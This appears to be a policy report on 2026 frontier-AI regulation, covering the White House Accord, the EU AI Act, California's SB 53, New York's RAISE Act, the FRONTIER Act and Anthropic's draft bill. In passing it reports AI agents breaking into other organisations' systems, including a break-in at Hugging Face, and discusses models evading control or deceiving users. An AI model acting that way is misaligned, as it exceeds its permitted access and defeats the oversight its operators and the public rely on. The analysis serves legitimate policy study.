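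### The White House Accord

By September, several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

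The Accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and aim to stop models from hacking systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
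3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in a similar way. The system is useful because engineers under pressure to release a model are poor judges of their own safety work. But a bank also has a supervisor who can read the audit and punish the bank. Under the Accord, the auditors report to the company's own board. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. A company that lied to customers about passing an audit might face a deception claim under consumer law, but failing the audit would not by itself break the Accord.

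According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

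Mascellino reports that the companies also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. Until they agree on these, an outside auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but has no common standard for judging whether those controls are good enough.

### The case for the label

The NSA may know things a developer doesn't, such as which foreign groups are attacking American power companies and which flaws they use, so it can judge some of a model's dangers better than the developer's own testers. The government also has its own systems to protect. HSF Kramer cites a press report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. Officials would reasonably want to fix those before a similar model became available to foreign spies.

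*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more broadly that AI will affect the balance of power between states as nuclear weapons did. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose a strategy with three parts. The first is deterrence, in which the threat of sabotage discourages any country from seeking dominance through AI. The second is nonproliferation, which would keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other hostile groups. Governments would track advanced chips, and developers would protect their weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The third is competitiveness, which includes making more chips in the United States, because a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply.

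They oppose one way of treating AI as strategic, a secret government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, because rivals would probably notice its huge data centres and might attack them. They also want governments to do more to prevent theft than the 2026 measures do. The executive order promises confidentiality and cybersecurity for models that companies share with officials, but it doesn't require a company to guard the weights on its own servers.

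The nonproliferation proposal is the most useful part for deciding who should get a new model, but its benefits may not last long. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. As with controls on weights, the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems.

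However, repairs may be too slow. Suppose a new model finds 3,000 serious flaws in software used by hospitals and utilities, and the software's makers can fix 20 a day. They would fix 600 during a 30-day preview and need 150 days to fix them all. Doubling the daily rate would cut the total to 75 days, while a longer preview would give the makers more time without speeding up the repairs.

### Pressure, power and distrust

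Critics object most to the government's use of informal pressure without published standards. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is voluntary in practice, because a company that declines to take part risks sudden export controls. Anthropic's experience suggests that taking part doesn't remove that risk. The supply-chain designation is another threat because the Washington ruling accepts that a supplier's contract terms can help justify excluding that supplier.

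This much discretion also invites suspicion of favouritism. The Straits Times notes that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. There is no evidence that donations affected any decision about a model, but without published criteria officials can't easily dispel the suspicion.

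The Stimson Center makes a related argument that letting officials and developers together choose the "trusted partners" concentrates power, because a few agencies and large companies get the strongest tools first. A small security firm might be as careful as a large one but have nobody in Washington to recommend it. The Center accepts that restricting access to Mythos may have been right at first, but it would put more effort into faster patching and stronger defences. It points out that the administration has proposed cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million, even though CISA must help carry out the June order.

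Allied governments have their own reasons for distrust, since the order gives American agencies a preview but guarantees nothing to allies whose hospitals run the same software. HSF Kramer describes the overall policy as unfettered use for the US government and less access for foreign businesses, governments and individuals. The Stimson Center shares the senators' worry that customers abroad will turn to Chinese models, leaving American officials less influence over how other countries use AI.

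### Safety duties or access for the state?

The table applies the four questions to each measure.

| Measure | Who may have access | What may cross a border | Safety duties | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" contracts | The military and its contractors, for any lawful purpose | No rule | None for the developer | Department of War |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government first, then trusted partners | No rule | None | NSA, Treasury and CISA |
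| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Approved organisations first | No published rule | None published | Administration officials, informally |
| White House Accord | No change | No rule | Controls, audits and board oversight, without penalties | Company boards and outside auditors |

The measures mostly give the state access to frontier AI. Only the Accord calls for general safety work, and it leaves enforcement to the companies. In the contract dispute, the state's access conflicted with a developer's safety limits, because the Department treated two restrictions that Anthropic considered essential for safety as grounds for excluding the company. American nuclear law, by contrast, gave the state control and also required reactor operators to show that their plants were safe.

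Giving officials access to a model can make it safer if they act on what they learn, but Fable 5's safeguards changed in June only after Commerce had used export controls. If the NSA found during a 30-day preview that a model would help any user shut down a power grid, the executive order would not require the company to fix the model or officials to warn the grid's operator.

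## Laws written for frontier models

The European Union, California and New York have created a legal category specifically for frontier models instead of extending older rules to cover AI. Developers of models in that category have safety duties even if their models are not exported, relied on by banks or sought by armed forces.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, crossing this threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because the European Commission can designate a model below it after considering its training data, test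 results and number of users. Wide use can therefore bring a model under stricter rules, as it does under DORA but not under export control.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception. For example, a developer might have used 2 × 10^25 operations on a training run that went badly and ended up with a model weaker than several that anyone can download. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is insufficient.

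Developers of these models have four special duties. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers who publish the weights still have these duties. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's covered model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

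The Act states the duties in a few lines, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Signatories must examine four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

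The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the DORA example, with €36.5 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be about €1.1 billion, six times the most it could owe under DORA.

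In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay its separate rules on high-risk uses. The amendments would not have changed the compute threshold or the four duties.

The Act excludes AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to the French army must still meet the Act's requirements for civilian use. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which leaves it unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

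### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

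Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that many frontier companies already followed. Building on existing practices made the law easier to pass but limits what it can achieve. A company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for how strict that framework must be.

Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers don't have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the same theft.

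New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version prohibited the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to SB 53. The amended act covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. They must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

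CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act lets an official stop a model's release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create that power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

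Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights would count as an incident even if nobody was harmed.

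Further duties depend on how much a developer spent on AI and how much it earned over the previous three years. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework, register with Commerce and pay for an annual independent audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would need continuing assessment by a verification organisation licensed by Commerce.

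Unlike SB 53, the bill requires Commerce to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, not just whether the company followed them. They would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. But those benefits might go mostly to the developer and its customers, while other people suffered the damage.

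Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms, but those are a reason to lower the threshold.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model evading control. An order could cover internal use, and could apply to everyone or only to certain users.

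The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order but could choose the hearing officer. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days unless renewed.

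Courts could review only final orders, except on constitutional claims. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could end before any court heard a non-constitutional challenge. But the Secretary would have to describe the danger and say what would end the order, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

The bill would also prevent federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That provision might not have stopped the June order, because Lutnick's letter instead cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. A future secretary could cite the same danger to use export law again.

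LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it went to two committees on 23 July. In August, after the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Even committee approval might not have helped much, since none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor as of September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

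### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo notes that the 37-page text never names the company, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the bill represented proposals the company had promoted since June.

The draft's threshold is 10^25 operations, so it would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act, though it also has a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers every 180 days and notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The two proposals differ most in what would happen after such a report.

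| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Much the same |
| Proof required | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | A detailed case, which the court would judge without deferring to Commerce |
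| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| State law overridden | Rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | The same, plus states' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act would both override much of the new state law. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's override. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The Great American AI Act's override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date.

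*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out safety advocates' objections to the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. He also thinks the draft's limits on states could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

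Hashim prefers the draft over the FRONTIER Act on some points, including company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had written the draft because policymakers wanted to see its ideas as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft went to a small number of congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Cimino conceded that the clause on state law was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was already open to overriding state law in June, when it wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal.

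Calvin's objection about the balance of harms is fair but probably overstated. Commerce would already have had to prove an imminent danger to dozens of people, and few judges would give more weight to a developer's lost subscriptions than to that danger. Bullock's objection is harder to answer, because developers could choose and pay their evaluators, and no official could reject a lax evaluator.

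Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the government shut down two of its models in June on about 90 minutes' notice. But under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay on sale while a court without technical expertise decided, for example, whether it helped amateurs make a pathogen. Congress could instead let Commerce suspend a model immediately and require a court to confirm the order within a week.

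### Regulating the model, its uses or the company

All these laws start with training compute, and most then factor in the company's size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should start with the company instead.

They doubt training compute will remain a good guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. That extra work happens after training, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the generation of artificial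 training data, and the operations of a model that keeps learning while customers use it.

A law could apply to models based on their dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring the company under regulation.

They also reject regulating uses of AI as the main approach. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered an employer who simply advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Rules for users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people, because the user may be unable to detect the deception and may be its victim.

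One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models relies on a comparison between drugs and banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank fails at something else, so regulators supervise the bank. Hosted models are more like bank products, since attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards. Some dangers also don't come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff, a stolen training method, or hundreds of small models working together. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar premise but would put the main defences where people use AI.

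Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. The table applies that wording to three hypothetical developers that sell their models in Europe and the United States.

| Developer | EU presumption | FRONTIER Act | Carnegie sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion a year; largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
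| Start-up that has spent $300 million in all; model took 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Release and incident reports only | Not covered |
| Security firm that spends $50 million adapting an open model for hacking; 4 × 10^24 in total | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A spending test is useful for cases like the first developer, which could keep every model just below 10^26 operations, run thousands of copies at once and have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. Compute and spending tests could both miss the third developer, because a small company can make a dangerous model cheaply by starting from someone else's. Only a test of what the model can do, like the NSA's classified cyber test, would reliably identify such a model.

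A spending test is still probably the better way to decide who must have a safety framework, security checks and regular audits, since these are duties of an organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some role for rules about models and uses. The FRONTIER Act already combines two tests, using compute to determine whether a developer is covered and spending to determine how much it must do. If meeting either test were enough for coverage, the Act would also cover the first company.

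### What these laws leave to other regimes

These laws don't normally restrict who may use a model or where its weights may go. A Californian developer could meet every duty in SB 53 and the EU AI Act and still give its weights to a company in Beijing, unless export law prohibited it. But the laws do fill a gap in export control by addressing the security of weights that never leave the country.

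They also do nothing to keep a service running. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the Lisbon bank would lose its fraud checks, just as it would after an American order, and would have to rely on the exit plan that DORA requires.

The penalties in these laws go to governments, so victims need product liability, contract or other claims to recover their losses. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state law, including most ordinary negligence claims against developers. However, it would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. For example, a city that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue a verifier that had carelessly approved the developer's safeguards.
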